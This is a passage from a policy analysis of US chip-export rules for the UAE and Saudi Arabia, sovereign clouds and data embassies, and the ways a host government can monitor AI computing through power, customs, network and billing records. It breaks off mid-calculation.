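In May 2026, a year after the accord, the Emirati ambassador confirmed that a first batch of advanced Nvidia chips had arrived. On July 10, BIS stopped requiring individual licences for chips going to a list of approved recipients in the UAE, under a rule published in the Federal Register as *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026).

BIS moved the UAE into a favoured group of countries that includes South Korea and many European states. Companies in this group can generally receive advanced chips without a licence, but BIS kept the licence requirement for the UAE unless the final recipient and all end users are on the approved list.

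The list covers UAE government agencies, including the armed forces, but not state-owned companies or government contractors unless BIS approves them by name. It also covers eight American companies (Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI) and their subsidiaries. G42 and Core42 are on the list too, but their approval expires on April 6, 2027. To keep their approval, they must become American companies by then or apply again.

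Khazna, the G42 subsidiary that rents data centers to Microsoft, is not on the list. The rule extends approval to the subsidiaries of American companies in general, but G42's entry names only one subsidiary, and Core42 has its own entry. Khazna therefore seems to need separate approval to buy advanced chips for itself, though it could presumably keep housing Microsoft's chips.

Other companies can ask to join the list. The commerce secretary has 30 days to decide, in consultation with the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser. BIS also intends to look favourably on licence applications involving MGX, the Abu Dhabi fund that owns part of Khazna.

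Approval does not remove the controls on Chinese customers. Covington's *US Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026) explains that suppliers still need a licence if the chips are for a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China. They also need one if they know that someone will use the chips to train a model for a Chinese party with a military-intelligence purpose or for weapons of mass destruction. BIS placed the November 2026 remote-access rule in the same part of the regulations, so it should also apply to approved recipients such as Core42.

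Suppose Core42 orders 20,000 GB300s for its own data center. Before July, its supplier had to apply for a licence, so BIS learned about the order before the chips shipped and could demand new safeguards. Now the supplier can ship the chips without applying, once it has checked that Core42 is on the list and made sure it has no reason to suspect a prohibited use. The usual five-year record-keeping rules still apply, but the rule itself does not require Core42 to count the chips every quarter, submit to an audit or report large training runs.

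If Core42 then rents 5,000 of the chips to a French start-up, the start-up probably does not need approval either. BIS has long held that renting out computing power is not an export, so the phrase "all end users" more likely refers to those who take possession of the hardware than to those who rent it. Including renters would also defeat the purpose of the campus. American hyperscalers hope to serve nearly half the world's population from it, and Commerce could hardly approve every customer in advance.

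BIS expects the rule to eliminate only about 50 licence applications a year, but this could still mean a large loss of information, since the November 2025 approval for G42 alone covered 35,000 chips.

### Saudi Arabia's partnership and its two kinds of operator

The US government has published even less about its arrangement with Saudi Arabia. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) has one sentence on an AI memorandum of understanding, which would give Saudi Arabia access to "world-leading American systems" while protecting US technology from foreign influence. Governments often use such memoranda to avoid creating legal obligations.

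The two countries' foreign ministers signed what appears to be the same document under the name Strategic Artificial Intelligence Partnership. Their *Joint Statement* (2025) is longer but no more helpful on monitoring, since it does not mention inspections, customer checks or reports. It covers chip supplies, AI applications, infrastructure and investment, and praises Saudi Arabia's land and energy resources.

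The negotiations over the chips were more detailed and, according to Al Majalla's *Buying a brain*, covered where Humain would store the chips, who could have access to them and what network they would join. The United States ruled out Chinese equipment in the data centers. Saudi Arabia accepted the need for safeguards but limited what it would allow. The resulting terms are presumably in Humain's licence, so the licence is the main known source of enforceable duties to the United States.

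How much the US government can learn about a data center in Saudi Arabia depends heavily on who operates it. Amazon and Humain are investing more than $5 billion in an "AI Zone", where Amazon Web Services will run the cloud and Humain will build its own language models. The US government can demand records from Amazon there, as it can from Microsoft in Abu Dhabi. Humain also plans to run a separate network of data centers itself, using Nvidia chips and starting with 18,000 GB300s. To learn about those data centers, the US government has to rely on Humain's licence conditions and the threat of withholding the next shipment.

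The Saudi government should find it much easier to get information from Humain than from Amazon, because its sovereign wealth fund owns Humain and Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman chairs the company. But as with G42, the state would be supervising a company run by its own leaders.

### Who has which duty

The table compares the two countries as of late 2026. The licence terms are secret, so the entries about them are based on Commerce's brief description and the conditions Chavez expected. The July 2026 rule covers only the UAE.

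| Duty | UAE | Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|---|
| Screen customers | Each cloud operator; both governments have promised to improve the checks | Amazon in the AI Zone, Humain in its own data centers; no published joint procedure |
| Count chips | Suppliers record shipments; operators track what they hold; G42 is developing a live view for US partners | Suppliers record shipments; Humain reports to BIS, but on what is unknown |
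| Inspect | BIS, which has an export control officer in the country; UAE promises audits and oversight by both governments | BIS, if the licence gives it the expected inspection rights; Saudi role unpublished |
| Secure the site | G42 for the buildings, cloud operators for their servers | Humain for its own data centers; division with Amazon in the AI Zone unpublished |
| Report diversion | Licence holders to BIS; no specific duty in the July rule for approved recipients | Humain to BIS, presumably under its licence; duty to Saudi authorities unpublished |
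| Suspend supply | US Commerce Department, by changing the approved list or refusing a licence | US Commerce Department, by refusing or revoking a licence |

The host governments have few defined duties under either agreement. Both can inspect a data center under their own laws and can stop it from operating. But neither has published a commitment to check the data center's chips on a schedule or to give the United States a list of its customers. The UAE has at least publicly promised joint oversight.

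Chavez compared the Gulf deals for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University and found that they differ in how much control Americans have over operations, how clear the governance is, and how much sovereignty the host keeps. The Microsoft–G42 partnership has an American cloud operator and a formal agreement. At Stargate UAE, American companies should run the AI systems, but the rules were unsettled. In Saudi Arabia, Amazon will operate the cloud in the AI Zone without any published security framework, and Humain will both own and operate the Nvidia data centers.

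Chavez attributes the differences in governance mainly to how closely the US government was involved. The Microsoft deal drew sustained attention from several agencies and from Congress because of G42's Chinese ties, while officials took a lighter approach to the Saudi projects. The hosts also wanted control and used their money and ownership of the buildings to get it.

Saudi Arabia has since signed its partnership and Humain has received its licence, but neither step has made the governance much clearer to outsiders. Chavez's ranking of the projects therefore still seems right as a measure of American oversight. A ranking by how much the host could monitor should be roughly the reverse. Chavez considers Humain's own data centers the riskiest for the United States because a Saudi company controls the whole system, and Saudi officials could see the most there for the same reason.

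### From approved shipments to approved companies

When BIS replaces individual licences with a list, companies take on most of the monitoring. Suppliers have to look for signs of a prohibited use, and operators have to know enough about their customers to keep Chinese developers out. The rule gives the UAE government no new duty. The government is also an approved recipient, so if its armed forces train a model on their own chips, the government would be the obvious body to monitor them.

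For some computing, nobody has a clear duty to monitor. The French start-up's training run would concern neither the supplier nor BIS, and Core42 would have to examine it only if its own policies or an unpublished agreement required it to. Individual licences may have had the same gap, but each new one gave officials a chance to add a reporting requirement. Officials now have to change the rule or make a separate agreement to add one for approved companies.

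Supporters of the change emphasise speed. Varghese, in *UAE gets easier access to US AI chips*, points out that licences take time and create uncertainty for companies planning large investments, and G42's year-long wait for chips supports this. Chavez, who wants stronger oversight, also warns that Huawei and Alibaba will not wait for Washington to decide. If a delay leads an Emirati customer to choose a Chinese cloud company, the United States may have no access to its records.

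They also argue that the UAE has earned American trust. Its embassy cites the nuclear agreement and GlobalFoundries, an Emirati-backed company that makes sensitive chips for the US military. GlobalFoundries is weak evidence about data centers in Abu Dhabi, because it makes those chips in New York and Vermont, under American jurisdiction. The US customs post at Abu Dhabi's airport is a better example, because American officers there inspect travellers and enforce American law before they fly. The UAE has thus already consented to foreign enforcement on its territory, which international law otherwise forbids. It could also consent to chip inspections, but no published agreement provides for them.

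The US government's reasons for trusting the UAE were only partly about export controls. In the July rule, it praises the country's controls but also cites its investments in the United States and its help in the Iran war. Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, also links the decision to the UAE's growing importance in American strategy toward Iran. The UAE may be a good military ally and still have trouble tracing who owns a front company.

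Critics worry first that chips will be diverted to China. Chavez considers some risk of this unavoidable and also raises a problem of scale, which the CSET brief calls "drift". An operator might start with 100,000 licensed chips, then add a few thousand at a time until its data center is far larger than what American officials reviewed. G42 can now expand this way in the UAE without applying for a license, provided it stays on the list and follows the rules on Chinese customers.

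Scale makes checking harder, though not impossible. If the UAE imported 500,000 GB300s a year in racks of 72, inspectors would have about 6,900 new racks to account for. They could check a random sample. If 1 percent of the racks were missing, the chance of finding at least one gap in *n* checks would be about

1 − 0.99ⁿ.

Fifty checks would give a 40 percent chance, and 300 would give 95 percent. A small team could manage that, but only with a complete list of where the racks should be. BIS would have to compile that list from supplier and operator records, because it no longer receives an application for each large order.

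Some critics doubt that the Trump administration would act on what it found. ChinaTechNews' *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) reports that MGX had invested $2 billion in the crypto exchange Binance using a cryptocurrency issued by World Liberty Financial, a company linked to the president's family. Senator Elizabeth Warren called on the commerce secretary to testify about the July rule and its security risks. A report by Democratic staff of the Senate Banking Committee raised the possibility of a "pay to play" scheme involving Emirati investments and US policy. Helberg has rejected the suggestion of improper influence, arguing that the United States wanted to export the chips anyway. No investigation has found wrongdoing. Still, the United States both supplies the chips and polices them, so it needs to be willing to stop the supply, and such financial ties make that willingness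 harder to trust.

BIS could have combined speed with more verification. Its 2024 validated end-user program made audits and regular reports a condition of approval. Chavez found no Gulf company that had joined the program by October 2025, perhaps because the requirements were strict. A shorter set of public conditions for the UAE list, such as a quarterly inventory and a report on any very large training run, would delay few shipments. BIS could also require companies to send the inventory to an Emirati regulator.

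The April 2027 deadline may instead bring G42 under more direct American control. TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres*, citing Bloomberg, reports that G42 executives have held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies. G42 could also set up a new company in the United States, and it has not made a final decision. The July rule does not define what counts as becoming a US company. If G42's headquarters or ultimate parent moved to the United States, American officials could demand its records as they demand Microsoft's. The UAE would keep its authority over the data centers, but the United States would become the home state of the company the UAE has relied on to build its AI industry.

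## The case for legal separation: sovereign clouds and data embassies

Under the other three positions, some government can in principle inspect all the computing in a data center. Legal separation prevents this for part of the computing. A sovereign cloud limits what the foreign operator can do with the host state's data, so Microsoft can run a ministry's systems in Abu Dhabi but should not be able to read its files. A data embassy limits what the host state can do with a foreign customer's data. Both arrangements can protect secrets, but they can also keep governments from seeing what the computers are being used for.

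### Abu Dhabi's sovereign cloud

In March 2025, the Abu Dhabi government signed a multi-year agreement for a sovereign cloud with Microsoft and Core42, a subsidiary of G42. Abu Dhabi's Department of Government Enablement (2025) expected the cloud to process more than 11 million digital interactions a day between government bodies, residents and businesses. More than 47 government bodies are involved, according to Gulf News' *With AI and data explosion, creating ‘sovereign cloud’ is the key*. Some of the machines may be in Khazna's data centers, where, according to Data Center Dynamics, Microsoft and G42 had been planning a sovereign cloud since 2023.

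Azure supplies the machines and the cloud software, and Core42 adds a control layer, an application called Insight. According to Core42, Insight continuously checks a customer's Azure setup against a library of more than 200 technical controls based on frameworks such as the UAE's National Cloud Security Policy. If a health department employee left a database unencrypted, or created it in another country, Insight should flag the mistake and recommend a fix.

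Insight mainly checks settings, so a department that trained an AI model on its servers could get the same compliance score as one that used them to book appointments. The application also lists all of a customer's cloud resources. This list is more useful for monitoring because a sudden order for 500 GPUs should appear there.

Encryption is the main protection against Microsoft itself. The customer manages the keys, which are kept outside Azure in a tamper-resistant device called a hardware security module. If the health department withdrew its key, Microsoft would be left with stored files it could not read. The service also offers confidential computing, which is meant to shield data from the operator during processing.

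Core42 does not specify who runs the external device. If a department runs its own, it controls access to its stored data. If Core42 runs the device, the department has replaced some of its dependence on Microsoft with dependence on an Emirati company whose parent Microsoft partly owns.

The division of administrative work is also only partly clear. Core42 provides Insight, each customer manages its own resources, and Microsoft presumably still administers the underlying machines. Core42's description does not cover whether Microsoft's engineers need Emirati approval before they work on those machines, and Microsoft remains subject to American demands for any data it can reach. Core42 recommends the Azure service for open, confidential and sensitive data, but directs customers with secret or top secret data to a separate private cloud.

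Core42's *Balancing innovation and sovereignty in the AI era* explains that each organisation can use Insight to track its own compliance. Insight does not show it other tenants' compliance. Suppose Abu Dhabi's government rented 500 chips in a hall of 10,000, and a French start-up rented 6,000. The government would have a detailed view of its own 5 percent of the hall but would learn nothing from Insight about the start-up. Core42 may be able to see all its clients' compliance records, but it markets the reports to customers' own compliance and audit teams, not to a regulator.

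A sovereign cloud therefore does little to help a host state learn about everyone's computing, though it leaves the host's territorial powers intact. It weakens home-state monitoring more, because the sovereign controls are meant to keep Microsoft from learning much about what the government runs. Microsoft still has to know how many machines the government uses in order to allocate them.

### Estonia's data embassy in Luxembourg

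The data embassy began as a backup for Estonia's government data. Cyberattacks in 2007 had shown how much the country depended on its digital public services, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Digital embassies get a global rulebook in WEF and Bain white paper* (2026). In June 2017, Estonia signed an agreement to host its data in Luxembourg. e-Estonia (2020) lists ten datasets for backup, including the land, business and population registries and the court system's files.

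The *Agreement between the Grand Duchy of Luxembourg and the Republic of Estonia* (Chambre des Députés, 2017) sets the terms for Estonia's data embassy. Luxembourg provides the room, and Estonia pays rent and owns the equipment. Luxembourg officials may not enter without Estonia's approval, although approval is presumed in a fire or other dangerous emergency. They also may not search or seize the data, which counts as Estonian state archives. Estonia may use any encryption in its official communications.

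Under its data embassy agreement with Estonia, Luxembourg kept its territory but promised not to use its enforcement powers in the one room covered by the agreement. Luxembourg's government explained to its parliament that the facility is not legally an embassy and that the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations, which protects ordinary embassies, does not apply to it. Estonian staff get no personal immunity, and Luxembourg's law supplements the agreement where applicable. Siim Sikkut, then the Estonian government's chief information officer, therefore overstated the arrangement when he told Euronews (2019) that "it's our territory, our jurisdiction".

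Estonia must not use the room in ways incompatible with the agreement's purpose or with international law, but the agreement gives Luxembourg no right to inspect the room. If a tenfold rise in the room's electricity use led Luxembourg to suspect that Estonia was training an AI model there, and talks failed, Luxembourg could ask for arbitration. Each country would have two months to appoint an arbitrator, and after three months either could ask the president of the International Court of Justice to fill any vacancies. Luxembourg could also end the agreement, but only with 24 months' notice.

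These delays matter little for a room that holds copies of a land register, but a hall with thousands of AI chips could finish a training run before the arbitrators met.

### Saudi Arabia's draft Global AI Hub Law

On April 14, 2025, Saudi Arabia's communications regulator published a draft Global AI Hub Law that would extend the idea from government backups to commercial computing. Clyde & Co's *Saudi Arabia releases a draft Global AI Hub Law redefining digital jurisdiction* (2025) explains that a "hub" would be a whole data center, or a physically isolated and clearly marked section of one. The table combines that summary with CMS's *Shaping the future of data sovereignty* (2025).

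| Type of hub | Who runs it | Who uses it | Whose law applies | Agreement between the two states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private | A foreign government, called the guest country | The guest country only | The guest country's | Required |
| Extended | An approved operator | The operator or its subscribers | The guest country's | Required |
| Virtual | An approved cloud provider incorporated in Saudi Arabia | The provider's customers | For customers' content, that of an approved foreign state where the customer is domiciled or incorporated | Not always required |

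A private hub would resemble Estonia's room in Luxembourg, but with broader protection. Pinsent Masons' *Saudi Arabia offers data sovereignty to foreign countries with ‘AI hub’ law* quotes a provision for immunities that would cover staff as well as premises, communications, data and technology. The two governments would settle the details in their agreement.

An extended hub would suit a hyperscaler such as Amazon, which could run one under American law for customers around the world if the United States became a guest country. The guest country would have to guarantee that the operator complied with the relevant laws and with international best practices. Al Tamimi & Company's *Saudi Arabia Unveils Draft AI Law* (2025) notes that the operator would normally remain subject to Saudi law for its business outside the hub.

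The virtual hub departs furthest from the Estonian model because it gives authority to the customer's country. Suppose a French start-up rents 5,000 chips from a Saudi cloud provider, and Saudi Arabia has approved France for this purpose. French courts and authorities would have exclusive jurisdiction over the start-up's content and could order the provider to produce it. If an Indian bank rented the next row of servers, Indian law could apply there. Richardson and colleagues list the country whose users' data is stored in a data center as one of several possible claimants to jurisdiction. The draft would make the customer's country the main claimant, even if the provider's parent company was American.

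#### The powers Saudi authorities would keep

Saudi Arabia would keep some authority over the hubs. According to *KSA* (O'Connell, 2025), a new "competent authority" would keep a register of all hubs, approve each virtual hub, and monitor compliance with international standards on security, privacy and lawful conduct. Saudi officials could also enter a private hub to deal with a critical threat such as a fire or a national emergency.

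In virtual hubs, Saudi authorities could "take action" if they reasonably considered that hosting or processing the content could be a harmful act against Saudi Arabia or another state. The Council of Ministers could end any hub arrangement to protect national security, or if Saudi Arabia no longer had diplomatic relations with the guest country.

These exceptions may worry customers. Computer Weekly's *Data embassies and US embargo halt give Saudi AI hope* quotes Stephen Beard of the property firm Knight Frank, who called the proposal "optically a fantastic move" but asked, "Who decides the law in Saudi Arabia?" Trust would depend largely on how often the authorities used their powers. If they treated every unusual workload as a threat, few foreign governments would trust the separation.

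Monitoring would be difficult because Saudi officials would need evidence before they could reasonably call a training run harmful, and most of that evidence would be inside the hub. The register would list who ran the hub and which country's law applied, but law firms' summaries of the draft mention no duty to report large training runs. The authority's power to monitor "lawful conduct" might support such a duty, although a guest country could object that lawfulness inside the hub depends on its own law.

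Ending an arrangement could also take too long. A virtual hub would keep its legal protections for at least 120 days after termination so that customers could move their data. For private and extended hubs, the agreement with the guest country would set the period. A customer with 25,000 H100s running at 40 percent of their 16-bit speed could reach 10^26 operations, the main reporting threshold in President Biden's revoked order, in about 117 days. The customer could therefore start a run that large on the day a virtual hub lost its approval and finish it while the protections still applied, unless Saudi authorities learned enough about it to use their power against harmful content.

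#### The draft's status

The consultation closed on May 14, 2025, but Saudi Arabia has not enacted the draft, according to CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia*. CMS adds that the draft would not regulate AI systems, despite its title. In July 2026, DGA Group's *Saudi Arabia's New Digital Economy* highlighted nine new Saudi technology policies and consultations, but not the hub law. The government may still be revising the draft or may have turned to other priorities.

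Other Gulf states have gone further. Bahraini law has allowed foreign law to apply in approved cloud facilities since 2018, and the UAE has made data embassy agreements with France and Italy, according to Computer Weekly.

### Trust and access to computing

Data embassies appeal to governments that need more computing than they can build at home. The World Economic Forum's *AI Infrastructure in the Age of Sovereignty* (2026), written with the consulting firm Bain & Company, points out that a single AI training facility may need at least 200 acres of land and a large, constant supply of power. Small or poor countries may be unable to provide either, and even a country that could provide both might not want to pay for a data center it would use only part of the year.

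Suppose Estonia wanted to train a medical model on its patients' records but had too few chips. It could already rent chips in Saudi Arabia, but Saudi authorities might then demand the records. A private hub would let Estonia use the chips under Estonian law, and Saudi Arabia would gain a customer it might lose if it insisted on inspecting the work.

The World Economic Forum also sees data embassies as an alternative to data localization, in which a government requires companies to keep certain data inside its borders. With a data embassy, Estonia could let its patients' data leave the country without giving up legal control of it. The argument is strongest for countries that already trust each other, and the Forum advises governments to start with political allies.

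With data embassies, companies could apply one familiar set of rules in Saudi Arabia instead of adapting to another country's law. Supporters told Computer Weekly that this would reduce compliance costs. Data embassies might also make it easier for Saudi Arabia to get American chips. According to EnterpriseAM, Bloomberg suggested that they could let the United States keep control of computing power in the kingdom and prevent China from using it for advanced military AI.

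A bilateral agreement would appeal to Washington because it could give American officials advance permission to enforce American law on Saudi territory. The United States would then monitor an American extended hub as its home state, with the host's consent. But the gap in current American rules would also apply there, so a French start-up could train a dangerous model at the hub without either government learning about it.

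### The World Economic Forum's framework

In May 2026, the Forum and Bain published a framework for data embassies, which they call digital embassies. The Forum had announced the project at its January meeting in Davos, where a session with Malaysia's digital minister and a Swiss state secretary discussed a "Vienna Convention for digital embassies", according to Digital Watch's *Digital Embassies for Sovereign AI*. Unlike a convention, the framework is not binding, and the Forum offers it as a starting point for negotiations between governments.

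The framework covers political commitment, the legal basis, data management, technical safeguards and daily operations. It recommends agreeing on immunities, access rights, disclosure and how to handle disputes before any data moves. One of its technical principles permits end-to-end encryption without giving keys to an intermediary. Such encryption would protect Estonia's medical records, but it would also prevent the host from learning about a workload by reading the traffic.

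Several of the Forum's recommendations would create records. Agreements should limit the host state's requests for access to data, and the parties should log each request. An independent body, such as a joint commission, should regularly review audit results, important changes and telemetry (technical data that machines produce about their own operation). The Forum also recommends independent audits and "appropriate AI safety evaluations", with summaries of the findings.

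Most of this protects the guest country. Estonia could see from the log how often Saudi officials had asked for its data, but the log would not help Saudi Arabia find out whether Estonia was training a model. The safety evaluations could be more useful to both sides, though the framework does not specify which tests an operator should run or what should happen if a model fails. The joint commission is the most promising idea for monitoring because the host could learn something from it without sending its own inspectors into the data hall.

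### A clause for minimum reporting

Neither a sovereign cloud nor a data embassy has to leave the host completely uninformed. Saudi Arabia could still use customs and electricity records, and it would know who uses a private hub, because the guest country is the only user. But agreements that protect content would usually prevent the host from monitoring workloads. A short reporting clause could restore some of the information the host loses.

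In a sovereign cloud, the clause should cover tenants outside the government's share and require the same kind of customer reporting that Malaysia could add to its proposed law. Microsoft would tell an Emirati regulator each large customer's name, how many chips it uses and when. Abu Dhabi could ask for this when it renews its contract, but a general licensing rule would work better because Microsoft may have promised other customers confidentiality, and a legal duty could override that promise more easily than a contract with Abu Dhabi could.

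Reports on the government's own share need to go to someone outside the government, because otherwise it would be reporting to itself. Insight already lists each customer's resources, so Core42 could probably summarize which chips each department used and for how long. An auditor independent of both G42 and the department could then check the summary without seeing patients' files.

For a data embassy, the guest country could declare the number and type of AI chips in the hub every quarter and report any job above an agreed size. A threshold of 10^25 operations would cover a customer that used 2,500 H100s at the same 40 percent utilization for about four months. The operator could estimate a job's total operations from the number of chips and the length of the job, without opening the customer's data. Estonia's backups in Luxembourg would fall far below the threshold, so this clause need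 not burden data embassies of that original kind.

The reports could go to a joint commission like the one the Forum recommends. If a declaration did not match the host's import and electricity records, the commission could demand an explanation within, say, ten days. If the guest country did not answer, the host could suspend the AI chips but leave the storage running. That would be much faster than the 24 months Luxembourg would need to end its agreement, and the guest government would keep access to its own registers.

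Some guest countries would refuse a reporting requirement, because even a chip count could reveal how much computing a defence ministry had. A dishonest government could split one large job into several smaller ones to avoid reporting it. A host that insisted on reporting might also lose customers to a neighbour that did not. Saudi Arabia could reduce these problems by keeping individual reports confidential and by agreeing on the same clause with Bahrain and the UAE.

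The clause is easiest to add before the first hub opens. The Saudi government can still change its draft by itself, whereas Luxembourg now needs Estonia's consent to amend their agreement.

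## What a host government can observe about the computing on its soil

Without the operator's help, a host government can usually work out how large a data center is. With the right meter, it might also be able to tell that someone there is training a large model. To find out who is training it, the government needs the operator's records, and even the operator may not know what the model is for.

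The table lists the main sources of information and the most detailed level of monitoring each one can support.

| Source | What it shows | Level | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power and cooling data | Approximate number of chips; signs of training if the meter is fast enough | Facility, sometimes workload | Electricity utility, or the operator if it generates its own power |
| Satellite images | Location, construction and cooling equipment | Facility | Anyone who buys or collects the images |
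| Customs records | Declared chip imports and exports | Facility | Host's customs service |
| On-site count | Chips present on the day | Facility | Inspectors |
| Network traffic | Volume and timing; content only after decryption | Hints about workload | Telecoms companies outside the site, operator inside |
| Billing and customer records | Who rented how many chips, and for how long | Customer | Operator or reseller |
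| Operator telemetry | How hard the chips work and how they communicate | Workload | Operator |
| Chip-based reports | Location; perhaps later, proof of the work done | Facility, possibly workload | Whoever can read and authenticate the chip's reports |

### Estimating the size of a 200-megawatt site

Suppose an American company operates a 200-megawatt AI data center in Abu Dhabi, the size of the expansion that Microsoft and G42 announced in 2025. Assume that each accelerator, or AI chip, needs 1.5 to 2 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling. At 2 kilowatts, the site could hold

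200,000 kW ÷ 2 kW = 100,000 accelerators,

and at 1.5 kilowatts it could hold about 133,000.

Real sites suggest this range is reasonable. Colossus 2, a data center in Memphis, Tennessee, had roughly 770,000 GPUs and needed nearly 1 gigawatt for computing in July 2026, according to *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space* (2026). That is 1.3 kilowatts per GPU, apparently not counting power for cooling.

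The number of chips is only a rough guide to computing power, because newer chips do more work with the same electricity. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks large data centers, estimates in its profile *Google Omaha* that a Google site in Nebraska has computing power equivalent to 199,000 H100s on 237 megawatts. It projects 904,000 on 395 megawatts by the third quarter of 2028. At those ratios, a 200-megawatt site would have the equivalent of about 168,000 H100s today and 458,000 in 2028. An Emirati official with only an electricity bill could therefore be wrong about the site's computing power by a factor of nearly three.

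Customs records can narrow the estimate if they give the type of chip. The government can also check them against the site's power draw. If customs had recorded 70,000 chips going to the Abu Dhabi site, but the site was drawing 180 megawatts, that would be enough for at least 90,000 chips at 2 kilowatts each, and the operator would have to explain the difference. A lower power draw than the records suggest would prove much less, because the chips might be idle.

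Inspectors could count the hardware. At 72 chips per rack, 100,000 chips would fill about 1,400 racks, and a small team could walk past them all in a day. To check serial numbers, the team would have to open the servers, which would take longer, or trust the operator's software to read them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) also suggests comparing the facility with its design documents, as nuclear inspectors do, which could reveal a hidden room of undeclared chips. Security cameras, which most data centers already have, could help show whether anyone moved chips between inspections.

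Satellite images are less useful to the UAE at a site it has already approved than at an undeclared one. They are also useful to foreign governments, which need no permission to take them. Large sites are hard to hide because of their cooling equipment. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* uses that equipment to estimate their capacity.

Small data centers are much harder to find than large ones. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that satellites can reliably detect data centers above about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100s. This conclusion is based on a single open-source test, in which the software found every site above that size and missed all four below it. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or hotel, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-meter shipping container. The threshold for the US remote-access rule is roughly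 760 H100s, which need little more than a megawatt, so a host government could easily miss a site large enough for the rule to apply.

Electricity records alone can't reliably identify a data center, since smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also draw steady power all day. The records may also omit electricity from a site's own power plant. Colossus 2, for example, gets its electricity from a dedicated gas plant about 1.5 kilometers away, across the state border in Mississippi. Researchers detected the plant's pollution from space, but a host would do better to require such a site to install a meter.

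### Why power use alone cannot settle what ran

Training, which repeatedly adjusts a model, and inference, which uses the finished model to answer requests, can both keep the same chips busy. If the Abu Dhabi site drew a steady 170 megawatts for a month, it might have been training one enormous model, running a popular chatbot, or doing some of each.

Total energy use does not even fix the number of calculations. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, describe a chip's power draw as

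*P = rF + P₀*,

where *F* is the number of operations per second, *r* is the energy per operation, and *P₀* is the power that goes to everything else. A meter measures only *P*. The operator can change *r*, for example by using numbers with fewer bits. If each operation takes half as much energy, the chip can do twice as many for the same electricity.

Using measurements on Nvidia A100s, the researchers calculated how much hidden computing an inspector with a perfect power meter might be unable to rule out. In the worst case, it was 116 percent of the machine's capacity. The figure can exceed 100 percent because hidden work may use a faster number format than the declared work. A schedule they designed to match the expected energy use hid computing equal to at least 41 percent of capacity. The worst-case figure fell to 5.9 percent when the inspector had much more information and could re-run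 the declared work under the same operating conditions.

If these percentages held for 100,000 H100s in Abu Dhabi, and all the hidden operations were useful for training, 41 percent of capacity could perform 10^26 operations in about four weeks. At 5.9 percent, it would take more than six months. Re-running declared work would therefore greatly limit hidden training, but the host would need the operator's code and data, or a trusted facility that could use them on its behalf.

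### What a faster meter could add

During a large training run, thousands of chips calculate together, then exchange results before starting again, so their power use rises and falls about once a second. Monthly energy totals don't show this pattern. Power use during inference also varies, but usually less regularly, because requests arrive at different times.

*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), by the same three researchers, presents software that follows this rhythm even when it speeds up or slows down. In tests on simulated five-minute recordings of a data center's total power, the software detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs and gave a false alarm in 1 percent of recordings without a large run. It needs a meter that takes at least two readings a second, each averaging the power over no more than half a second. A billing meter that records consumption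 every half hour would miss the signal.

Power metering is the most promising way for a host to learn about workloads without the operator's help, because the host could order the utility to install the meter outside the data center. The software detected a training run even when it accounted for only a fifth of the simulated site's power. In Abu Dhabi, a run with that share of the power would use 20,000 chips or more.

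An operator who knew about the meter could try to disguise the rhythm. Most of the eight methods the researchers tested had little effect. The most successful one hid training in up to 73 percent of the five-minute recordings, but watching for a full day still caught 87 percent of such runs. In small experiments, disguises of this type required 93 to 267 percent more computing to train an equally good model. The researchers do not know whether the increase would be similar for a frontier model.

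The method has practical limits too. A false-alarm rate of 1 percent would mean about three false alarms a day from a single site, although the full-day test would give a false alarm on only about one day in a thousand. Some inference is regular enough to look like training. Equipment that smooths a data center's power use, which a grid operator might want anyway, could remove the signal unless the meter was between that equipment and the computers. The researchers simulated all the power data because they had no access to measurements from a real site with many GPUs.

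At a commercial cloud site, the biggest problem may be that training is usually legal. Emirati officials might correctly infer from the meter that someone was training a large model, but the readings would not identify the customer or show whether the run exceeded a limit.

### Network traffic and the control plane

Network traffic is another clue. A chatbot has to send answers to its users, whereas a training run may exchange little data with the outside world for weeks. If the site in Abu Dhabi drew full power but sent out little data, officials would have reason to suspect training. They could not be sure, because a company might instead be using a model to process a large collection of documents already stored there.

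The host's telecoms companies can measure the volume of traffic but usually cannot read it, because data normally stay encrypted until a gateway inside the site decrypts them. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes a device that would sit behind this gateway and calculate a short digital fingerprint of everything entering or leaving. An inspector would receive only the fingerprints, but could later choose some at random and require the operator to send the original data to a secure facility, which would check that the data matched the declared work.

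If the operator had misreported one record in a thousand, checking 3,200 records would give a 96 percent chance of finding at least one error. The device is meant to stop the operator from secretly sending a model out through the monitored cables, but it would not prevent the operator from training one in secret. Cankaya and colleagues have published only a design, and they expect a demonstration version to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

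The control plane can provide information that no outside sensor can. An Emirati inspector standing in front of 1,400 racks could not tell which ones a particular customer was using, but the control plane's logs should show who had them, when, and which chips could work together on a single job.

The host could compare these logs with its own count. Suppose the inspectors found 100,000 chips. The logs might show 55,000 rented to customers, 30,000 in use by the operator, and 12,000 idle or under repair, leaving 3,000 unexplained. The operator could falsify its logs, but they would have to agree with the power readings and unannounced inspections.

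To observe the computing, the host needs to read the logs but doesn't need to control the machines. A daily copy of the logs stored in Abu Dhabi would let officials read them without being able to shut down or alter a customer's job. If the logs existed only in the United States, the UAE would depend on Microsoft to send them, because Khazna, as the landlord, could not supply them.

### From a customer's bill to its workload

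Billing records are the obvious place for a host government to start. Heim and colleagues, who proposed using cloud companies as record-keepers, found that customers can fake much of their identity information but would have great difficulty altering the record of which machines they rented and for how long.

From those records, a regulator can calculate the most computing a customer could have done. Suppose a French start-up rents 20,000 H100s in Abu Dhabi for 60 days. At their full 16-bit speed, the chips could perform

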